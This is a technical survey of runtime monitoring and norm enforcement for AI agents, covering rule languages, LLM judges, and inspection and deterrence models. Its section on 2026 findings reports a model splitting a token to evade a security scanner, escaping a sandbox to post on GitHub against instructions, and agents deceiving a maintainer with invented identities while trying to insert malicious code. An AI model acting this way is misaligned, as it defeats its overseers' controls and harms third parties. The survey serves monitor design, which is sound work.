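Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for rules that check an agent's next action before it happens. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. For example:

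- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** ask the user to confirm.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or make the agent's own language model reconsider.

The largest test used 750 risky programming instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved code that can leak secrets indirectly, for instance through its timing.

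Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. Every instruction in the test was risky, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate for normal use, and a builder would still have to measure how often the rules interrupt ordinary programming.

In a second test, a simulated household robot received ten kinds of hazardous instructions. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the kind. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios of a driving test. A check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole task.

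These results are good for known hazards, but people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about hazards nobody has described. For example, one rule stops the robot from pouring water onto a laptop, but its trigger is the action "pour", so it would not stop the robot from putting the laptop in a full sink.

Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. The model's rules stopped 87% of the risky code, 96% of the household hazards and five of the eight traffic violations. (The paper's summary calls the 96% "precision", but its results describe a detection rate.) Some rules were too narrow and others too broad. One protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, and another banned all pouring, even for watering plants.

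### Turning written policies into rules

A company's policies may fill a handbook. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use the language model GPT-4o to turn such documents into rules in temporal logic:

1. The model extracts each policy and rewrites it as a rule about facts that are either true or false.
2. It splits vague rules into concrete ones and merges duplicates.
3. The program groups the rules by the action they concern, so that it can later skip irrelevant ones.
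4. It learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples, so that an unreliable rule counts for less.

When the agent proposes an action, the monitor retrieves the rules for that action and uses models and other tools to establish the facts. It allows the action if

P(with the action) − P(without it) ≥ ε,

where P is higher for situations that satisfy more of the heavily weighted rules, and ε sets how strict the monitor is.

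The main test used recorded runs of a web agent in six environments, including a shop and a discussion forum. The researchers produced violations by either corrupting the agent's memory or manipulating the web pages. The ranges below cover both kinds of attack.

| Method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | GPT-4o calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 1 | 6–7 |
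| A separate question about each rule | 82% | 15–18% | 27–32 | 75–80 |
| Chen and colleagues | 90–92% | 4–6% | 10–11 | 31–34 |

Chen and colleagues report that their monitor uses 65% fewer model calls and 58% less time than asking about every rule, but it takes about ten times as many calls and five times as long as asking a single question. Its 90% recall is the share of broken rules that it identifies, not the share of violating runs that it flags. If violating and compliant runs were equally common in the test, the table implies that the monitor flagged 86–87% of violating runs and the single question flagged 54–58%.

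Chen and colleagues also let the monitor send feedback to an agent while it worked. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, this raised the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy from 23% to 51%, though almost half still broke it.

Several systems from 2026 check an agent's actions without calling a language model while the agent is working. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates that allow or block each tool call within microseconds. The gates accept facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot pass a check by claiming that the user agreed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates customer-service policies for an airline and a shop into Datalog, a logic programming language. Enforcing these policies changed the average running time by less than 7% and the average cost of model calls by less than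 4%.

The evidence is mixed on whether such gates help agents finish their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates can raise task success, because the forbidden changes to records that they block would sometimes make the task impossible to complete. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested its own gates and found no significant effect. The results may differ because a gate has nothing to block when the agent already follows the policy.

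A gate can give consistent answers that are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that executable rules do not prove the policy is complete and recommends testing them on scenarios written by other people.

### Predicting a violation

A rule against collisions is of little use if it triggers only once a crash is unavoidable. The guards in Alechina and colleagues' work look ahead, but they need a complete model of the system. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a model from recordings of the agent.

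In their household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three facts define the model's states: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. The program counts how often one state follows another and estimates

P(from i to j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding 1 keeps the model from ruling out a possible move just because the recordings do not include it. The monitor then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

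*ProbGuard* first tested its method on simulated driving software that does not use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven test cases. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of these came 0.01 seconds before, which is less time than the roughly 0.1 seconds a check takes. The false-alarm rate was 75% with θ at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, the setting that produced the longest warning, 39 seconds.

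The household test used an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions.

| Response | θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

Warning the agent worked better than stopping it at a threshold of 0.3. It led to half as much unsafe behaviour and almost as many completed tasks. An owner who can't accept an unsafe rate of 14% would have to stop the agent at a strict threshold and lose most of its usefulness.

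Calculating the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision. Computing it in advance for every state reduced the monitor's delay to less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states. The researchers used 30 recorded runs for each task, but their formal accuracy guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household setting. An owner who gives the agent a different language model should record new runs, because the agent's behavior may change.

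### Language-model judges

Accuracy alone can mislead when evaluating language models that judge whether norms were broken. In an early study, *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) gave three models 80 short stories about a family and asked which of ten household norms somebody had broken. The best model, ChatGPT-4, agreed with the human verdict in 86% of cases, but it missed 51% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4% of the compliant cases. These figures imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a monitor that never reported any would have been right in about 79% of cases.

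A judge can also flag compliant behavior as a violation. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 207 cases under four policies. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations (90%) but also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases (73%), so only 24% of its reports were correct. None of its reports were correct on one policy that the researchers rated critical. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and outsiders might have labeled some cases differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement between the judge and the annotators.

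A high detection rate may even come from a judge that cannot detect anything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model with 14 billion parameters, which is fairly small, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults of four types. However, none of these faults changed the reply, so the judge had exactly the same input as for the original run and flagged the original just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

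flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the same runs without the fault,

which was zero here. When the instructions told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and records from real agents are likely to be messier than those of a scripted support desk.

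Sometimes the whole record of an agent's actions is not enough to show whether it complied. If a policy forbids sending confidential files to clients, and only a separate database lists which files are confidential, a judge that reads only the agent's messages cannot tell whether the agent broke the policy. This is another case of the detectability problem, and a better judge cannot solve it without the missing facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies such cases in 600 runs by five leading models. Its checker has access to the organisation's data and simulates each action's effect on that data before allowing the action. The checker was right 93% of the time.

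Verdicts may also depend on how the norm is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that republished copyrighted health information. An LLM judge rated the run safe all three times. When the researchers moved an exception about authorisation to the start of the policy, without changing its meaning, the judge rated the same run unsafe. A builder can test for this by rewording each norm several times and counting how many verdicts change.

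### A cheap rule before an expensive judge

A monitor can save most of the judge's cost by using the judge only on actions that a cheap rule has flagged. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are violations. A rule that costs 0.01 per action flags 95% of the violations and 10% of the compliant actions. A judge that costs 1 per action flags 90% of the violations and 3% of the compliant actions.

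The rule costs 10 in total and flags 117 actions, of which 19 are violations and 98 are compliant. The judge then examines all 117, which brings the total cost to 127. It confirms about 17 of the 19 violations (90%) and wrongly flags about 3 of the 98 compliant actions (3%).

| Design | Cost | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 10 | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Judge only | 1,000 | 18 | 29 | 38% |
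| Rule, then judge | 127 | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Judging everything costs 873 more than the combined design and catches about one more violation. The extra cost could be justified if a single violation can cause a disaster, but not if violations are minor.

The last row assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the rule's, so that the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of compliant actions whether or not the rule has flagged them. This may well be false, because the features that lead a rule to flag a compliant action can also lead a judge to flag it. In the worst case, all 29 of the judge's false alarms are among the 98 compliant actions that the rule flagged, and the combined design raises as many false alarms as the judge alone. The cost stays at 127 either way, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in precision.

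If both stages miss the same violations, the combined design catches slightly more than the table shows. The rule misses one violation and the judge would miss two. If the rule's miss is one of those two, the combined design catches 18 violations instead of 17. But the judge can then no longer check the rule. A builder who gave the judge a sample of unflagged actions could expect it to recognise 90% of the violations among them if the errors were independent. If the misses were shared, it would recognise none, and the rule would appear to be perfect.

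The same problem affects a monitor that reports whatever either stage flags. If the stages' errors were independent, the monitor would miss only 0.5% of violations (5% × 10%), but if the judge misses every violation the rule misses, the monitor would miss 5%. Both stages are likely to miss the same violations when they read the same incomplete record, as with the confidential files. To find these violations, somebody has to check a sample using other evidence.

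The combined design also cannot catch violations that the rule misses, however good the judge is. If the agent found a way around the rule, so that the rule flagged only half of the 20 violations, the monitor would catch 9.

### What developers and testers found in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent getting around a rule. The agent was a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and OpenAI had given some of its staff access to it. While the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, a scanner blocked it for using an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It wrote openly that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

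In another case, the model's instructions were to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. A monitor for such cases has to account for which instruction takes precedence as well as what each one requires.

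OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Reviewing whole sequences can take a lot of computation. A monitor that reread the full record after each of 1,000 actions would process about 500,000 entries. Rereading it after every 50 actions would reduce this to 10,500, but a violation could go unnoticed for up to 50 actions.

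OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the misses were of low severity. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or sample size, so outsiders cannot compare this monitor with the others. The severity ratings are also debatable, because one miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

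The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in a cybersecurity test took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

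These figures do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Errors in some prompts led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits. The 19 actions were also not independent, since most belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. A monitor that checked only for compliance with written instructions would have had no rule to apply. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the records using automated scans and expert reviewers.

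One agent had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A monitor that reviews each run separately could miss this kind of cooperation, even if it checks every action. AISI is now restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

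## Setting inspection rates and penalties

In most tests so far, the agents behaved the same way whatever the monitor did. But an agent that weighs consequences may comply to avoid a penalty. The monitor then only has to check often enough that the expected penalty outweighs the benefit of a violation.

### The deterrence condition

Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, model agents that violate a norm whenever they expect a higher reward from violating it than from complying. How often the monitor must check such an agent depends on five quantities:

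- g, the agent's gain from a violation
- P, the penalty
- c, the share of occasions that the monitor checks
- d, the detection rate of a check
- f, the false-alarm rate of a check

An agent that violates the norm can expect g − cdP, assuming that it keeps its gain even when the monitor catches it. An agent that complies can expect −cfP, because the monitor sometimes penalises it by mistake. Complying is at least as good as violating if

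c × (d − f) × P ≥ g.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 50, a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the checking rate must be at least 10 / (0.85 × 50), or about 0.24.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 50 | 24% |
| 100% | 0% | 50 | 20% |
| 60% | 2% | 50 | 34% |
| 90% | 73% | 50 | impossible |
| 90% | 5% | 100 | 12% |
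| 90% | 5% | 500 | 2.4% |

The row marked "impossible" uses the error rates of the language-model judge in the *PROBE* study. That judge flags compliant agents almost as often as violators, so complying barely lowers an agent's chance of being flagged. An agent would still gain more by violating even if the judge checked every action.

Doubling the penalty halves the checking rate needed for deterrence. Replacing an already good sensor with a perfect one saves much less. If each check costs 2, the perfect sensor reduces the cost of checking over 1,000 occasions from about 470 to 400, so for deterrence alone it is worth at most about 70 more than the good one.

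The builder seldom knows exactly how much an agent gains by breaking a norm, and the gain may differ between agents. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20, checking 24% of occasions deters about half the agents, and deterring all of them requires checking 47%.

### What limits penalties

The formula seems to imply that penalties should be very large and checks rare. The economist Gary Becker reached this conclusion in 1968, and Spengler, in a paper on corruption, summarises it as maximum penalty with minimum detection effort. With a penalty of 5,000, the monitor in the first row of the table would need to check only about one occasion in 400.

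Raising a fine above what an agent owns adds no deterrence. If an agent owns 30, a fine of 5,000 deters it no more than a fine of 30, so the monitor has to check 39% of occasions to prevent violations. An agent that can leave and return under another name may have even less to lose.

High penalties also make mistakes more serious. When the checking rate is just high enough to deter, a compliant agent loses an average of

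f × g / (d − f)

per occasion to false alarms, here about 0.59. This average is the same for every combination of penalty and checking rate. But with a penalty of 50, the agent pays 50 on about one occasion in 85, while with a penalty of 5,000 it pays 5,000 on about one in 8,500, which could ruin it. Only a more accurate sensor reduces the average.

If minor violations carry the maximum penalty, an agent that has decided to commit one has no reason to avoid a serious one. Very rare checks also leave the owner with too little data to estimate how common violations are.

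The formula assumes that agents respond only to the average penalty, which may not be true of people. In the experiments reported in *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022), randomly applied punishment did not sustain cooperation.

### The inspection game

So far the checking rate has been fixed, but an inspector may react to the agents, for example by checking less often when checks find nothing. The inspection game describes this situation, with each side choosing without observing the other's choice and neither committing in advance.

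Suppose an inspection costs 2, always detects a violation and averts a loss of 20. The gain from violating is 10 and the penalty is 50, as before.

| | Owner inspects | Owner does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −40, owner −2 | agent +10, owner −20 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, owner −2 | agent 0, owner 0 |

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no pair of definite choices is stable, because one side would always want to switch. The token scheme had the same problem with deliberate violations, because checkers would stop checking once nobody broke the rules. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

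If a share x of agents violates the norm, the owner loses 20x on average by not inspecting and always loses 2 by inspecting. The owner is indifferent when 20x = 2, so violations settle at 10%. If the owner inspects a share y of occasions, an agent gains 10 − 50y on average by violating the norm and 0 by complying. The agent is indifferent when y is 20%.

The violation rate therefore depends only on the owner's costs, and the inspection rate only on the agent's gain and penalty:

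| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Penalty rises from 50 to 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Gain rises from 10 to 20 | 40% | 10% |
| Inspection cost falls from 2 to 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Averted loss rises from 20 to 40 | 20% | 5% |

A higher penalty might reduce violations at first. Inspections would then find fewer violations, so the owner would inspect less often, and violations would return to 10%. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police, and argued that the game was more realistic than the usual economic approach.

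Imperfect sensors make the outcome slightly worse. With a detection rate of 90%, inspecting a violation averts a loss of only 18 on average, so the violation rate settles at about 11%, even if false alarms do the owner no harm.

### Objections to the result

The result does not hold for every penalty. If the penalty is below 10, agents gain from violating the norm even if the owner always inspects, so every agent violates it. Raising the penalty from 9 to 11 would reduce violations from 100% to 10%, although the owner would have to inspect 91% of the time.

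Other objections concern the model itself. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs into smaller parts and rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies. In this version, more severe punishment may reduce offending. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, to argue that the paradox disappears when the population is finite.

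The equilibrium also requires inspectors to know how common violations are. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2009) considers inspectors who are rewarded for success. If these inspectors believe that few violations go undetected, they put less effort into detection, which weakens deterrence and leads to more violations. In the example above, an owner who thought violations were half as common as they are would become indifferent only when the actual rate reached 20%. A monitor with a low detection rate can easily create this false belief, which is another reason to make some checks at random.

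Even if these objections are right, a higher penalty may not work if inspectors can respond by checking less. An owner should find out whether they can before raising the penalty.

### Announcing the policy in advance

An owner can avoid the game by committing to an inspection rate. Suppose the owner announces that a program will inspect a random 21% of occasions, and the agents believe it. A violation then earns an agent 10 − 0.21 × 50 = −0.5 on average, so rational agents comply. The owner pays an average of 0.42 per occasion for inspections and loses nothing to violations. Without the commitment, the owner loses an average of 2 per occasion.

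Committing to an announced inspection rate restores the effect of the penalty because the rate no longer falls when violations do. At a fixed rate of 15%, violations are still profitable with a penalty of 50, but a penalty of 100 deters them. With the higher penalty, the owner could also lower the announced rate to 11% and still deter violations. Spengler notes that, according to Tsebelis, Becker's result holds only in a decision-theoretic setting, where no opponent reacts to the agent's choices, and a binding announcement creates such a setting.

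But once everybody complies, every inspection costs 2 and finds nothing, so the owner is tempted to stop inspecting. To make the announced rate credible, a program can select the cases with random numbers that the owner cannot override, and an independent party can publish how many inspections took place. With a rate of 21%, 1,000 occasions should produce between about 185 and 235 inspections. The owner should announce the rate but keep the individual targets secret, since agents could otherwise violate the norm whenever no inspection was due.

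### When fines pay for the monitoring

Fines may cover some of the cost of enforcement, so a designer might choose the detection rate that brings in the most money. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents travelling along eight lanes, each with a compulsory direction. Ten agents were present at any time. Each knew its own position and the probability of detection, but not where the other agents were. 1% of the agents' moves failed. If the monitor detected an agent going the wrong way, it turned the agent round and fined it.

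The simulations ran for a million steps each, with detection probabilities from 1% to 13%. Monitoring costs rose exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents, and each sanction cost a further 0.05 reward units. Fines exceeded costs up to a detection probability of about 9%, and profit was highest at 3%.

Fagundes and colleagues warn that such weak enforcement may cause so many coordination problems that the norms become useless. An enforcement body that depends on fines needs agents to keep violating norms, so maximising its income is a poor goal. The designer should first set a limit on violations and then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. A longer version of the work, *Imperfect norm enforcement in stochastic environments* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and Ossowski, 2014), measures how efficient enforcement is by the number of violations.

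The 3% figure should not guide other systems because the paper gives two values for the fine, 0.1 reward units in its text and 1.0 in its formal definition of the norm. Subtracting the cost of the sanction leaves 0.05 from the smaller fine and 0.95 from the larger one.

### Agents that misjudge the detection rate

Agents often have to guess how closely the monitor is watching. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) illustrates the consequences with an agent that crosses a 25-cell grid from one corner to the opposite corner. The agent is forbidden to stop in the middle cell. It gains 0.5 if it stops there undetected and loses 1 if the monitor detects it. It also gains 1 for reaching the far corner and loses 0.04 for each visit to an ordinary cell.

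Meneguzzi and colleagues had eleven agents each learn the best behaviour for a different detection probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, then moved them all to a grid where the probability was 50%. Agents that had learned to expect less detection incurred more sanctions than they expected and earned less. Those that had learned to expect more detection earned what they expected, so they had no reason to change their behaviour.

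An organisation could exploit this by monitoring newcomers closely and relaxing once they have formed their habits. On the grid, stopping in the middle cell is worth 0.5 − 1.5p on average, where p is the probability of detection, so informed agents would stop there once p fell below about a third. Suppose the monitor detects 50% of violations during an agent's first 20 trips and 20% during the next 180. The average detection rate is only 23%, but an agent that still expects 50% will keep complying.

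The published test does not demonstrate this saving. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that the overestimating agents could have earned more by exploiting the weaker enforcement. But under the paper's payoffs, violating the norm by stopping loses an average of 0.25 at a detection probability of 50%, so a perfectly informed agent would comply too. The test could show the saving only if the true detection probability were below about a third.

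The method also fails if agents experiment or share what they have learned. An agent that expects 50% detection and then stops five times without a sanction has good evidence that the rate is lower, since this would happen only 3% of the time at 50%, compared with 33% at 20%. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that choose their actions without knowing beforehand how closely the norms are monitored. Relaxing monitoring in secret is also incompatible with the honest announcement described above, and if agents catch an organisation doing it, they may not believe its next announcement.

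### Punishment by peers with limited resources

When agents enforce norms among themselves, the resources needed for punishment can become the main limit. *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment* (Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, 2016) describes a simulation of 1,000 agents. Each agent had four chances per round to defect, such as by downloading shared files without offering any. Each defection raised the defector's score by 3 and lowered every other agent's by 1. The defector's neighbours saw the defection and could punish it, and they could also punish one another for failing to do so. Each agent learned from experience how often to defect and how often to punish, and received a new punishment budget every round.

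Mahmoud and colleagues compared three methods:

- With fixed punishment, a punisher always pays 2 to make the offender lose 9.
- With adaptive punishment, the amount rises with the offender's record of defections, and the offender loses 4 for each unit the punisher spends.
- With budget-aware punishment, an agent divides its budget by the number of its neighbours, then spends more on those that defect more often than average.

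Suppose an agent has 12 units and 16 neighbours. Under fixed punishment, it can punish six times, although its neighbours have 64 chances to defect in a round. Under budget-aware punishment, it uses 0.75 units to punish an average offender, which loses 3 units. An offender that defects twice as often loses 6.

The table shows when the agents learned to defect rarely and punish readily. Every agent on the ring had the same number of neighbours. The other network had five hubs with very many connections, while the remaining agents had only a few each.

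| Method | Ring, budget of 12 units | Network with hubs: budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | up to 12 neighbours | at least 50 units |
| Adaptive | only with relatively few neighbours | 10 units |
| Budget-aware | all sizes tested, from 4 to 18 neighbours | 4 units |

With fixed punishment, agents used up their budgets on the first few defections and left later ones unpunished. The budget-aware method did better even though 12 units provide at most 48 points of punishment with it, compared with 54 with fixed punishment. When many agents can each punish an offender, it is better for each to punish lightly and keep some of its budget in reserve.

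The simulations limited the punishment budget, but every neighbour noticed every defection. Poor information may remove the benefit. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) notes that punishment becomes more frequent when agents have inaccurate information about each other's reputations, and that the result is often worse than if everybody always defected. Agents may also leave punishment to others to save their own resources, just as they may leave monitoring to others unless somebody pays them to do it.

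### When the agent cannot comply

A penalty can only change an agent's behaviour if the agent has a choice. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, present a programming language for agents that may not have time to meet all their obligations. Such an agent checks whether each plan will finish by its deadline:

next start + total time needed − time already spent ≤ deadline.

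It also has to avoid scheduling two tasks at once if both need its full attention. Suppose it is 9:00 and a household robot has to deliver medicine by 9:20, which takes 15 minutes, and mop up a spill by 9:30, which takes 20. Whichever task it does first, it will finish the other at 9:35 and miss that task's deadline.

An overloaded agent gives up the less important task, and a task's importance depends on the penalty for missing it, so the relative size of the penalties determines which norm the agent breaks. If the owner fines the robot more for a wet floor than for late medicine, it will mop first, and doubling both fines won't change that.

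Finding the best schedule is NP-complete, so Alechina and colleagues use a faster method. It ranks goals and sanctions, and treats one higher-ranked item as more important than any number of lower-ranked ones. The method can lead to avoidable violations. For example, an agent with three equally important tasks may commit to one that rules out the other two, when it could have completed those two.

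Other agents break norms by choice. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues describe an agent that decides whether to buy a public transport ticket. It compares the price with the fine, allowing for the chance of getting caught, and also considers its reputation and the public good.

A monitor could distinguish these cases with the feasibility test by reconstructing the agent's obligations at the time, how long each task takes, and when the agent was free. If no schedule would have met every deadline, at least one violation was unavoidable. Otherwise, the monitor can check how the agent spent its time. An agent that pursued its own goals probably chose to violate the norm, while one that worked on other obligations throughout may have planned badly.

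This requires more information than most monitors have. The language assumes that every plan's duration is fixed and known in advance, and obligations may come from several organisations. An agent could also exaggerate how long a task takes to be excused. The monitor can compare such claims with earlier records of the same task and require agents to report a conflict as soon as they discover it. An agent that uses the scheduling method above can report a conflict well before the deadline. The deterrence condition also applies to false excuses, so the monitor should check some excuses at random.

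In the first example of this section, a violator loses about 10.6 per occasion on average. Imposing this loss on a robot that could not comply would not prevent any violations. The owner could instead extend a deadline, assign the task to another robot or buy a larger battery. If a robot violates norms because it plans badly, it needs a better scheduler. Higher penalties or more frequent checks make sense only for agents that could have complied and chose not to.

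Some agents are unable to comply because of their own earlier choices. Suppose the robot whose battery died before it could close the window had passed an available charger at eight o'clock without using it. The monitor should then apply the feasibility test from eight o'clock, when the robot could still have met its obligation. Otherwise agents could escape penalties by letting their batteries run down.

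## What people can conclude from a monitor's reports

An owner uses a monitor's verdicts to set penalties, but other people act on them too. A family may let a robot handle medicine because its record is clean, and a company may stop reviewing an agent's work after a month with no reported violations. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people come to rely on machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot unsupervised. People misuse a machine when they rely on it beyond its abilities, and disuse it when they reject it even though it works.

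Lee and See describe how well trust fits a machine's abilities with three terms:

- **Calibration:** whether the level of trust corresponds to the level of ability.
- **Resolution:** how much trust changes when ability changes.
- **Specificity:** whether trust is tied to a particular function, or to a particular time or situation.

It is especially important to be specific about which norms a monitor can check. In the smart home, a monitor with only the air-conditioner package r1 cannot check n3, the ban on opening the window while the air conditioner is on. A family that trusts the monitor in general may take an empty report as evidence that nobody opened the window.

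People can trust a machine because of its performance, how it works, or why somebody built it. For a monitor, these correspond to its tested detection rate, its sensors and verdict rules, and the interests of whoever runs it. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

### Trusting the agent and trusting the monitor

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, argue that monitoring can substitute for trust only in the narrow sense of trust in the agent's own willingness and competence. To rely on an agent, people need enough trust overall, and controls and guarantees can supply part of it. But control also requires new trust, for example in the controller.

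Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that prevents violations by influencing the agent from control that limits the damage after a violation. Random inspections with penalties do the first, and an alert that prompts somebody to shut the window does the second.

This distinction affects what people can conclude from a clean record. In the inspection example, an announced inspection rate of 21% was enough to make compliance the agent's better choice. A thousand clean occasions under that policy are good evidence that the agent will comply on the next occasion under the same policy, but no evidence that it would comply without inspections. By its own calculation it would not, so an owner who stops inspecting because the record is clean can expect violations.

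### What silence and alarms are worth

Suppose 5% of agents break a norm in a given month. The monitor reports 60% of the violators and also, by mistake, 5% of the compliant agents. For 2,000 agents, the numbers are:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Compliant agents | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Only 60 of the 155 reported agents (39%) are violators. Of the 1,845 unreported agents, 40 are violators, so the absence of a report lowers the chance that an agent is a violator from 5% to about 2%.

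These results depend on the starting rate of 5%. To separate the monitor's contribution from the starting rate, it helps to use odds, the number of violators for each compliant agent. With a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

odds after silence = starting odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

odds after a report = starting odds × d / f

In this example, a report multiplies the odds of a violation by 12, and the absence of a report multiplies them by 0.42. If 30% of agents were violators, the chance of a violation would be 84% after a report from the same monitor and still 15% without one. When d and f are equal, both factors are 1 and the reports carry no information.

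The absence of a flag can be stronger evidence than a flag. The language-model judge in the *PROBE* study flagged 90% of violations and 73% of compliant cases, so a flag multiplied the odds of a violation by only 1.2. The absence of a flag multiplied them by 0.36, making it slightly stronger evidence than the absence of a flag from the monitor above. A builder could use such a judge to clear cases, but it would clear only about a quarter of the compliant ones.

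"No violation reported" can also combine two very different groups. In the first section's example of 1,000 occasions, the monitor reported 753 as fulfilled, 2 of them wrongly, and left 198 undecided, including 18 violations. The violation rate is 0.3% among the cases reported as fulfilled and 9% among the undecided ones, so the combined rate of 2% is a poor estimate for either group. In this example, an undecided case is more likely to be a violation than a case picked at random.

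Repeated weeks without a report are weaker evidence that an agent complies if the monitor misses the same violators every time. Suppose 5% of agents break the norm every week, and the monitor catches 60% of them each week and raises no false alarms. If its misses are independent from week to week, the chance that an unreported agent is a violator falls to 2% after one week and to 0.05% after five. But if the same 40% escape every week because they act where there is no sensor, the chance falls to 2% after the first week and stays there.

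### Estimating the detection rate with planted violations

A monitor's own reports cannot reveal its detection rate, because the violations it missed do not appear in them. The builder can instead plant known violations and count how many the monitor reports. If it misses each with probability m, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence:

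m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

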